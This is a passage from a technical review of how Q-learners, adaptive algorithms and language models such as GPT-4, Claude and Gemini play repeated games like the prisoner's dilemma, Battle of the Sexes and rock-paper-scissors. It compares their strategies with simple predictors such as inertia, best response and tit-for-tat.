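| δ = 0.95, R = 32 | −14 | −44 | −44 | −32 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 40 | −27 | +2 | +14 | +8 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 48 | −28 | +4 | +12 | +12 |

Exploration helped in games where cooperation was very attractive and hurt in the others. Longer memory increased the gains in the most favourable games. At the baseline level of exploration, though, longer memory gave the learners no advantage over people. People had a significant lead in eleven of the twelve games when the learners remembered two rounds, and in all twelve when they remembered three.

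People also met a new partner in each repeated game, while each learner kept the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues instead rematched ten learners after every game, cooperation stayed below 10 percent unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

### Strategies that people rarely use

A trained learner no longer explores, so its strategy is a list of four responses that one can read directly from its values. Two of the four strategies that matter here are grim trigger and win-shift, lose-shift. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then always defects. Kasberger and colleagues named win-shift, lose-shift, which nobody had documented before.

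| Last round (own move first) | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Win-shift, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | C | C | D |
| CD | D | D | D | D |
| DC | C | D | D | D |
| DD | D | D | C | C |

In the four games with high R and high δ, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their longer-memory variants accounted for 83 to 95 percent of human strategies. The baseline learners never used grim trigger in these games. At R = 48, their most common strategy was win-shift, lose-shift, with a share of 56 percent at δ = 0.9 and 64 percent at δ = 0.95. Two learners that both use this strategy cooperate together in one round and defect together in the next, forever. Because such pairs cooperate in only half of rounds, the strategy's larger share at δ = 0.95 explains why cooperation at R = 48 was slightly lower there than at δ = 0.9.

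When a pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, tit-for-tat is wrong in every round, and so is inertia, which predicted people well. Best response and win-stay, lose-shift are each right half the time. Inertia is always right for a pair that has settled on permanent cooperation or permanent defection, so its accuracy on trained Q-learners can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the pairs observed.

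The cycle appears to be a mistake that outdated value estimates can sustain. With R = 48 and δ = 0.95, cooperating after mutual defection, as the cycle requires, is worth 735.9 in discounted payoffs. Defecting instead would bring 50 at once, then a round of mutual defection, and then the cycle again, for a total of 737.9. A learner with accurate values would therefore defect. But its estimate of what follows a lone defection may date from an earlier period of constant mutual defection, when the future was worth 25/(1 − 0.95) = 500 instead of 724. Defecting then seems to be worth only 525, so the learner cooperates and rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimate. At R = 48, underestimating that future by just over 2 is enough to make the learner cooperate, while at R = 32 the underestimate would have to be about 19. When the programmers kept exploration at 5 percent or more,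 the strategy became less common but did not disappear.

Watching the learners play doesn't always reveal their strategies. Two programs that cooperate in every round could both be playing tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift or unconditional cooperation, since these strategies differ only in how they respond after a defection. A model fitted to such a record could predict every move in it and still fail to predict play against a new opponent. To estimate strategies from play, Kasberger and colleagues had one learner deviate in three randomly chosen rounds and recorded how the other responded. They then tried to describe the learners using only strategies that people use. At δ = 0.95 and R = 48, the estimated probability that a learner followed its assigned strategy in a given round was 0.65, where a coin toss would give 0.5. With the full set of strategies available, the estimate was 0.99.

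These results also depend on who the learners train with. In the groups of ten with rematching, the win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared, and grim trigger supported most of the remaining cooperation.

### Which outcomes last

Simulations can't show whether cooperation survives because it is stable or because exploration stopped too soon. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, answered this question mathematically for learners with no memory of the last round. Each learner keeps one value for C and one for D, and updates them much as the reinforcement-learning baseline does. In the limit where experimentation becomes very rare, the learners can spend almost all their time only in permanent mutual defection or permanent mutual cooperation.

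Whether cooperation is stable depends on how the learners experiment. Suppose each learner chooses a random action with a small probability ε, regardless of its Q-values. The learners can leave mutual defection only if both try cooperating at once, which has a probability on the order of ε². A single player's experiment, with a probability on the order of ε, can start the move away from cooperation. As ε shrinks, joint experiments become far rarer than single ones, so only defection is stable.

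Under the softmax rule, an experiment is less likely when the action seems much worse than the alternative. Cooperation can then win. Dolgopolov's 2021 working paper gives the exact condition. Let R, P and S be the payoffs from mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. If both learners start with S as the value of C, then before the l-th round of joint cooperation that value is

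q(l) = R − (1 − α)^(l−1) · (R − S)

Let z be the number of joint rounds it takes for this value to reach P. Two learners with the same settings end up cooperating if

2 · Σ [P − q(l)] < R − P, summed over l = 1 to z

The left side measures how unlikely the learners are to move from defection to cooperation, and the right side measures how unlikely either is to stop cooperating. With R = 3, P = 0.5, S = 0 and α = 0.5, one joint round is enough. The left side is 1 and the right side is 2.5, so the learners cooperate. Slower learners in the same game, with α = 0.04, need five joint rounds. The left side is then about 2.7, and they end up defecting.

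Best response would predict defection in both cases. The condition above depends on S but not on the temptation to defect, and the reverse is true of the threshold for δ in the standard theory of repeated games. In principle, an experimenter could vary the two payoffs separately to find out which account fits a given player.

The condition fails for the Düsseldorf payoffs in all twelve games. Even at R = 48 and α = 1, the left side is 2 × (25 − 12) = 26 and the right side is 23. Yet the Düsseldorf learners, which used random exploration rather than softmax, cooperated in up to 66 percent of rounds. They had a memory of the last round, gave weight to future payoffs and eventually stopped exploring, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they do show how little one can carry over from one kind of Q-learner to another.

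### Chicken and simulated people

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can yield or dare. Both players get 0 if both yield and −10 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1. The single-round game has two equilibria in which one player dares and the other yields, and a mixed one in which each yields with probability 0.9.

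The paper uses programs in place of humans. Some are Q-learners that choose according to prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains (here 2.25 times as strongly). Ordinary Q-learners represent the AI. When the learners could remember two rounds, some pairs settled on one player yielding and the other daring. In other pairs, each player ended up yielding about 80 percent or about 60 percent of the time, which no equilibrium of the single-round game predicts.

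Waldner and colleagues describe these as mixed strategies, but the payoffs they report suggest that the learners used their memory to avoid daring at the same time, perhaps by taking turns. If two players each yielded 60 percent of the time, independently of each other, both would dare in 16 percent of rounds and each would average −1.6. At 80 percent, each would average −0.4. Pairs of learners averaged close to 0 under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. The human-like attitude to losses may have contributed little to this result, because it changed at most about 7 percent of choices, and the runs in which it changed more choices were not the ones with unexpected outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all the pairs ended up defecting, even with two rounds of memory.

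A third kind of agent did not learn. It worked out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then chose the action that would leave it best off given that reply. In Chicken it always dared, because the best reply to daring is to yield. This gave it a large advantage over the learners, which adapted to it. When it played a copy of itself, both dared in every round and each lost 10 points per round.

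### An algorithm that teaches as well as follows

S++, an algorithm by the computer scientist Jacob Crandall, is a more flexible way to profit from an opponent's learning than always daring. It chooses among a set of ready-made strategies, some of which try to lead the opponent to a particular outcome while others follow the opponent's lead. It drops strategies that fall short of a target it adjusts with experience, so it can try to dominate an opponent and then settle for a compromise.

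*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) tested S++ on 58 people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. They played four games for at least 50 rounds each, without knowing whether they faced a person or a program, and earned between $5 and $15 depending on their payoffs. Besides S++, they faced a model-based learner, which estimates how the opponent responds to each outcome of the last round and computes a best response to that estimate.

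In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Two model-based learners reached mutual defection in that time, as did two players using fictitious play. After 100 rounds, five other learning algorithms were still earning roughly what random play would earn. This slow learning makes it hard to compare most such programs with people, who can't play for thousands of rounds.

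Against human opponents, S++ earned about as much overall as people did, and the model-based learner earned less. Against S++ opponents, S++ earned more than people or the model-based learner did in all four games. Pairs of S++ programs were slower to reach the mutually beneficial outcome in Chicken, where each copy began by trying to bully the other, and some pairs had not reached it after 50 rounds.

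### When an agent shapes its opponent's learning

A best-response predictor assumes that an agent takes its opponent's behaviour as given. An agent that shapes its opponent's learning chooses moves partly for their effect on the opponent's later moves, so it may pass up the move with the highest immediate payoff.

Press and Dyson described extortion strategies in 2012. In one such strategy, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. If the opponent always defects, the agent soon defects too, and both earn 1. If the opponent always cooperates, the opponent averages 1.91 and the agent averages 3.73. An opponent that learns from its payoffs therefore has a reason to cooperate fully, although the agent gets most of the gain.

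Once the opponent does so, the agent cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. The best-response predictor is right in only 36 percent of rounds, while inertia is right in about 80 percent. The agent is still pursuing its own payoff, because defecting in every round would earn it 5 a round only until the opponent learned to defect as well, and 1 after that. To predict the agent, a best-response model would have to calculate the best response to how the opponent learns instead of to its moves.

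Some earlier programs of this kind assumed a learning rule for the opponent so that they could calculate how their own moves would affect its next update. Others updated slowly while the opponent updated quickly, so that they could observe the effects of their moves. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, a paper from Google, required neither the assumption nor the difference in speed. They trained small sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed programs with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The agents were not told which opponent they faced and had to infer it from its moves.

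Agents trained this way ended up cooperating with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed programs. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and to move towards the best response to it.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the first agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unequal terms.
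3. They let two such extorting agents play each other and continue learning. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training strengthened the change until both cooperated.

The first agent chooses its best response to the opponent's whole strategy rather than to the last move, so that response can include cooperation. Responding this way also lets opponents exploit the agent, much as the learners in Chicken yielded to an opponent that always dared.

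Two further experiments removed the need to infer who the opponent was. In one, the agents were told the opponent's identity or strategy at the start of each game. In the other, they trained only against another learning agent. Both experiments ended in mutual defection. The main result held across ten random seeds and for two training algorithms, but only in this game. The suggestion that large language models could come to cooperate in the same way is conjecture.

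Weis and colleagues did not test simple predictors on their agents. But in the same game, the best-response predictor would be almost perfect for the agents that trained only with each other and almost always wrong for those that trained with the mixed group.

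## Language models in the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes

An LLM agent can play sensibly from the first round because it can draw on what it learned about games and cooperation in training, whereas a Q-learner may need millions of rounds to settle on a strategy. The LLM's parameters don't change while it plays, so it can adapt to an opponent only through the history in its prompt. Most experiments stop after about ten rounds. Ten rounds are enough to see how a model opens and how it responds to a defection, but they provide few moves for distinguishing one simple rule from another.

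### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had language models play games described in text, with two players and two options each. In each of ten rounds, the model received a prompt with the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history so far, and chose between options labelled with neutral letters such as J and F. The models were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 (both 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B (both July 2023). The 2023 preprint covered only the OpenAI models. All five models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

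The models played one another and themselves in six families of games. The researchers divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely for its benefit.

| Game family | GPT-4 | Range of the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| Win–win (one outcome is best for both) | 0.99 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.87 | 0.73–0.84 |
| Unfair (the payoffs favour one player) | 0.84 | 0.64–0.83 |
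| Cyclic (there is always a player who wants to switch) | 0.81 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Biased (players gain by matching but prefer different options) | 0.80 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Second-best (both do well by settling for their second choice) | 0.76 | 0.47–0.74 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games that require coordination. But part of that gap comes from the games themselves, because good play can score higher in some families of games than in others. In the version of Battle of the Sexes described below, two players who take turns perfectly would each score only 0.85. The detailed results for single games are stronger evidence than the comparison between families.

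### A rule that fits GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. GPT-4 played against three fixed programs, and it cooperated in every round with the one that always cooperated. Against a program that always defected, it cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. It did the same against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on.

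The next table shows how many of rounds 2 to 10 each rule predicts correctly in these three records, which are simple enough to score by hand. For win-stay, lose-shift, payoffs of 8 and 10 count as wins.

| Opponent | Inertia | Best response | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Always defects | 8 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
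| Defects once | 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Total, out of 27 | 25 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 27 |

Only grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, predicts every move. It would also reproduce all three games if it played in GPT-4's place. Inertia misses just two moves, but those are the only times GPT-4 changed its action. Each of the other three rules predicts every move against two of the opponents but is nearly or completely useless against the third, so an experimenter who used only one opponent could easily have picked the wrong rule.

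GPT-4 behaved similarly under most changes of wording. Akata and colleagues varied the letters, the order of the options and the unit of payment. GPT-4 and the program that defected once still cooperated in the same round at most 10 percent of the time, except in two versions that paid in coins. GPT-4 also played the last round like any other.

But adding one sentence of information to the prompt could make GPT-4 break the rule. When told that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which is the best response. Akata and colleagues found that when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3.

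### Battle of the Sexes

In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If both choose football, one player gets 10 and the other 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often learn to take turns. The researchers therefore paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated, starting with the option GPT-4 preferred.

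GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. It matched the program in half the rounds and earned 50 points, but would have earned 85 by taking turns. Changing the cover story, the labels or the payoffs did not lead it to take turns.

Inertia predicts this record perfectly. The best response to the opponent's last move is right in only five of the nine scored rounds, because it always expects the program to repeat itself. Fictitious play is right in all nine. If b is the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose GPT-4's preferred option, that option has the higher expected payoff when

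10b > 7(1 − b), that is, when b > 7/17 ≈ 0.41

Because the program opened with the preferred option, b never falls below one half, so fictitious play predicts that option every time. A player who tracks only frequencies would stick to it just as GPT-4 does, because frequencies don't show that the program alternates.

GPT-4 failed to coordinate even though it had recognised that the program was alternating, and not just how often it made each move. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same game as one between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3.

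They then asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5 and matched the program in 80 percent of rounds. The method improved coordination, but it complicates research on beliefs, because asking a model for a prediction can change the behaviour that researchers want to explain.

The effect also appeared when GPT-4 played against people. In an experiment, 195 participants each played both games for ten rounds against GPT-4, either with or without the prediction step. With the step, people and GPT-4 coordinated more often in Battle of the Sexes, and people scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not change detectably. Participants also mistook the model for a human more often when it predicted first.

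### Asking for the whole strategy

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in games without a fixed ending. The models competed in tournaments alongside tit-for-tat, grim trigger and other fixed strategies. They made more than 30,000 decisions across seven tournaments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, and behaved in clearly different ways. But a tournament shows how a model responds only in the situations that come up.

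Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this limit by asking about every situation directly. They told each model the payoffs (the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0), called the options L and R, and described what both players had done in the previous round. They asked each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes. The models were GPT-4o (May 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The table shows the share of cooperative answers, with the model's own previous move listed first in each outcome.

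| Cooperation, % | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 | Win-stay, lose-shift, with chance |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | near 0 | 54 | near 100 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
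| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver is tit-for-tat with one change: it cooperates after mutual defection. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after the opponent has defected.

All five models always cooperate after mutual cooperation, so two players that start by cooperating will keep doing so whichever of the models they follow. The differences between the models would appear after one accidental defection. Two players following Claude Sonnet 4's answers would then take turns defecting, while two following GPT-4o's would defect permanently. Two strict win-stay, lose-shift players would both defect for one round and then return to cooperating.

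Inertia's accuracy varies just as much. For Claude Sonnet 4, inertia is right after mutual cooperation and wrong after the other three outcomes, so its score depends almost entirely on whether the opponent ever defects.

People rarely cooperate after mutual defection, which helped Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model predict average cooperation from opening moves. Most of these language models often cooperate after mutual defection, so predicting their average cooperation from opening moves in the same way would not work.

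Small open models also don't reproduce the large drop in human cooperation when partners change. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, ran five of them for 100 rounds and compared the results with published human data. People cooperated in 56 percent of rounds with a fixed partner and 29 percent with changing ones. The largest drop among the models was five percentage points, for Google's Gemma 7B (2024). Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) cooperated in every round of both conditions. The model figures seem to come from one run per model and condition, so the small differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

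### Changes of incentive and wording

Pal and colleagues knew each model's full strategy, so they could check whether two copies of a model playing it would be in a Nash equilibrium. If the game never ended, this was true of every model. If the game had a 1 percent chance of stopping after each round, it was true only of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

Forgiver shows why such a small change can matter. An opponent that always defects against it alternately earns 5 and 1, for an average of 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating. If the game can stop, defecting earns slightly more than cooperating, because the 5 comes first.

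The researchers then told the models the stopping probability and varied it from 0.01 to 0.5. A higher probability should make cooperation less attractive because it shortens the expected game. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did become less cooperative as the probability rose, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers throughout. The size of the probability did not affect Llama 3.3 70B either, although mentioning any probability changed its strategy from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger.

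In actual ten-round games between the five models, every model cooperated in every round when told the game would last at least ten rounds. When told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Inertia would have predicted almost every choice in these games, but not GPT-5's defection, which was the only strategic move.

A single sentence about goals had much larger effects. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, and "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate constantly. A model's strategy under one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its strategy under another, and ordinary instructions to an agent often include a goal of this kind.

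### Cooperation across twenty-five models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, recording 826,990 decisions. The prompts followed Akata and colleagues' format. Coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and an index of competitiveness ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

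The rate could rise or fall between generations of one developer's models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini, 2024) to 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash, early 2025) to 56.8 percent (Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025).

These comparisons within a product line are more reliable than the headline range. Sixteen mostly inexpensive models played against both each other and fixed programs. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs, with one trial per combination. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent. Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with a model's capacity, but the two groups faced different opponents, which could explain some or all of the gap. The OpenAI and Google comparisons do not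 have this problem because all four models were among the sixteen.

The agreement on coordination doesn't show whether newer models can take turns in Battle of the Sexes. Affonso's coordination category pools that game with the stag hunt, matching pennies and others, so a model could score well in the category while failing to alternate.

Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and after it had defected, pooling the cooperation games.

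| Model | After opponent cooperated, % | After opponent defected, % | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 92.8 | 4.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 72.2 | 1.5 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 83.6 | 0.3 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 77.5 | 2.8 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) | 2.1 | 1.0 | Unconditional defector |
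| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 14.3 | 22.2 | Anti-reciprocator |

Simple rules predict some of these models well. Tit-for-tat would have predicted at least 92.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's moves after the first round, whatever mix of opponents it met. For GPT-5 Nano, the best-response predictor, which always predicts defection, would have been right at least 97.9 percent of the time. These rates can't be used to judge how well inertia would have done, because they leave out the model's own previous move.

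The labels are less reliable than the rates. GPT-4.1, labelled a strict reciprocator, forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, labelled a grudge-holder, though a grudge-holder is supposed to forgive less. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are a more serious problem. In Pal and colleagues' study it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but here it cooperated in only 14 percent of rounds after its opponent cooperated. The studies differed in how much history the model saw, whether it knew the length of the game, how random its output was and which games entered the average, and neither shows which difference mattered.

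Models that behave similarly in earlier rounds differ in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 percent of games in each of the first nine rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 100 percent cooperation in round 1 to 57 percent in round 10, still well above the 10 to 20 percent typical of people in the final round. Affonso takes this high final-round cooperation as a sign that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may just not reason backwards from the end. Claude's decline could also be reciprocity, since more of the fixed opponents had defected by then.

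### Assigning play to a fixed strategy

Some researchers train a classifier to name the strategy behind a record of play. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used four labels: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. They proceeded as follows:

1. They simulated 10,000 games of ten rounds in which a program followed one of the four strategies against a random opponent. In some games, the program made the wrong move 5 percent of the time.
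2. They trained several classifiers to recover the strategy from the moves. The best was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order.
3. They applied this network, along with exact rules for clear cases, to 3,600 records of play by GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and Mistral Large (2024). They kept the 81 percent of records for which the classification had a confidence of at least 0.9.

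The LSTM was 98.4 percent accurate on simulated games with errors. Its accuracy in labelling language models is unknown, because nobody knows a language model's true strategy, and the model may use none of the four.

The simulated games were also easier to classify. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat make identical moves unless the opponent defects before the last round. A random opponent has a 1 in 512 chance of cooperating nine times in a row, so the training games rarely contained this ambiguity. It arises every time two language models cooperate with each other. About a quarter of the confident labels fitted more than one strategy, and the researchers counted those records under each strategy that fitted.

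The classifier can also make a different kind of error because its labels did not include grim trigger, a strategy that fitted GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4o in Pal and colleagues' baseline. As GPT-4's three records show, a grim-trigger player makes the same moves as tit-for-tat against a constant defector, and the same moves as win-stay, lose-shift against an opponent that defects once. The classifier would therefore label a player differently depending on its opponent, even if the player's strategy never changed.

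Overall, 29 percent of the labels were always cooperate, 26 percent always defect, 21 percent tit-for-tat and 24 percent win-stay, lose-shift. Huynh and colleagues regard this even spread as evidence of diverse strategies. The spread probably also reflects their prompts, which gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality.

### How payoff scale and language change the label

The main experiment multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. Before scaling, defecting instead of cooperating reduced a player's penalty by 2 if the opponent cooperated and by 4 if the opponent defected. This scaling changes neither the best response nor the equilibrium.

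The scale of the payoffs does change how a softmax learner plays. With β = 1, fictitious play predicts 40 to 45 percent cooperation at the smallest scale, where defecting saves a player only 0.2 to 0.4. It predicts almost no cooperation at the largest scale, where defecting saves 20 to 40. Huynh and colleagues obtained a similar prediction from an evolutionary model in which players copy more successful ones. In that model, 97 percent of the population always defects at the largest scale.

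In the language models, by contrast, the share of records labelled "always defect" fell from about 39 percent at the smallest payoff scale to 18 percent at the largest. GPT-4o's share fell most, from 49 to 21 percent, while Mistral Large's barely changed. The effect is statistically clear, but payoff scale accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in labels between records. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the decline may come from training for helpful behaviour and from human-written text about high stakes, but their experiment could not test this explanation.

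They repeated the experiment with three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Gemma 3 12B (2025) and Qwen3 8B (2025), using 30 rounds and payoff multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation again rose as the multiplier increased from its lowest values, but it peaked around multipliers of 1 and 10, then levelled off or fell. Higher stakes therefore went with more cooperation over only part of the range.

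The language of the prompt mattered too. Native speakers translated the same game into five languages and checked the translations by translating them back.

| Records labelled always defect, % | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large | Three smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 30 | 34 |
| Chinese | 28 | 18 |
| Vietnamese | 25 | 10 |
| English | 22 | 15 |
| French | 24 | 14 |

Arabic prompts produced the most defection in both groups. The other languages ranked differently between the groups, with Vietnamese in the middle for the large models and lowest for the small ones. A correction for language estimated on one set of models would therefore not apply to another. None of the simple predictors includes language as an input, and language affects neither the payoffs nor the history.

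### Forecasting from a few calibration scenarios

If a strategy label depends on the prompt, the payoffs and the language, researchers can instead measure a model in a few situations and forecast its behaviour in others. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a poster by Za, Panos and Čuhel shown at an event of the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, proposes a method for doing this. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. With 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, their method forecast held-out behaviour with an average R² of 0.51 and a best of 0.70.

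R² compares the forecast's errors with those of someone who always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 0.51 leaves 49 percent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.49 = 0.70 times the standard deviation of the behaviour being forecast. If a language model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the forecast would typically miss by 21 points, or by 16 at the best reported R². Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model of people in new sessions had errors equivalent to an R² of about 0.73, but it forecast group averages within one type of game, which is probably easier.

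Part of the unexplained half may come from instructions that affect models differently. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed some model families in opposite directions. Calibrating each model separately helps only if the calibration scenarios include that instruction.

Even a perfect forecast of a cooperation rate would not predict individual moves. A model that cooperates in half of all rounds might alternate, choose at random, or cooperate throughout half its games and defect throughout the rest. Inertia, which predicts that a player will repeat its previous move, would be right in none of the rounds after the first in the first case, about half in the second, and all in the third. But inertia can't forecast a cooperation rate in a new scenario, because it needs a first move to repeat.

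## Language models in 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors, which gave them much longer to adapt to an opponent than ten rounds would. The models played against the same programmed opponents that people had faced in an earlier study. The researchers then tested how well several kinds of behavioural model, including an extended version of EWA, predicted each player's next move. The best predictors were short computer programs written by an automated search. One of them, examined below, contains a piece of each of the three simple predictors.

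### Fifteen programmed opponents

A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3, a strategy that averages (3 + 0 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67 points a round against any opponent. To score higher, a player has to find and exploit a pattern in the opponent's moves, which may make the player predictable too.

The human data come from Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*. In their experiments, 411 people made 129,087 choices against fifteen programs, or bots, with one bot per game. Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule with 90 percent probability in each round:

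| Bots | What the next move depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The bot's own last move (bot 1 plays whatever beats it) |
| 3 and 4 | The opponent's last move (bot 3 plays whatever beats it, bot 4 copies it) |
| 5 and 6 | The bot's own last move and whether it won, lost or tied |
| 7 | The bot's own last two moves and its last result |

The other eight bots adapt by counting a particular kind of pattern in the opponent's moves, using it to predict the next move, and always playing the move that beats it. For example, one bot counts which moves tend to follow which, while another also takes the last round's result into account. In an earlier paper, *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul explain that such bots are hard to play against because, to avoid losing, people have to recognise how their own play is predictable and break the pattern.

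Wang and colleagues replaced the human players with four language models. These were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025), and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 (November 2025) and GPT OSS 120B (August 2025), the last of which anyone can download. Both companies have since released newer models. Each model played 20 games against each bot and made 90,000 choices in total. Before every round, it received the rules and the full record of earlier moves and results.

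The researchers tried to match the human experiment, but some differences could affect the comparison. People saw each result as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones, while the models could reread all of them. People also knew that the bot's strategy was fixed. The researchers left this out of the models' prompt but asked the models to consider the opponent's strategy, a step similar to the one that led GPT-4 to take turns in Battle of the Sexes. The printed prompt also gives no point values, so the models may not have been told that a win added more points than a loss took away.

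### Who won, and how quickly

People and language models won far more often than chance against the simpler fixed-rule bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and their advantage was clearest against bots 5 and 6. People and GPT OSS 120B did little better than chance against those two. Neither people nor any of the models did much better than chance against bot 7.

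Much of the difference came from speed. The three stronger models approached the best possible win rate sooner than people did, but people eventually reached a similar level. GPT OSS 120B's win rate instead fell as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model could not use a long history well. If so, more evidence about the opponent made its play worse, which none of the standard learning models would predict.

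The adaptive bots were harder for both people and models to beat. The two hardest bots exploited people and GPT OSS 120B, whose win rates fell below the one third expected from random play. The three stronger models won slightly more than one third of rounds against the same bots.

These results are much better than those of older models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues of a similar ten-round game, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play and GPT-4 did worse than people. A 300-round game gives a player more time to find a pattern, so newer models may account for only part of the improvement.

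### Equilibrium, EWA and a neural network

To compare predictors, Wang and colleagues used normalised likelihood, a per-move version of the likelihood. It is usually calculated as

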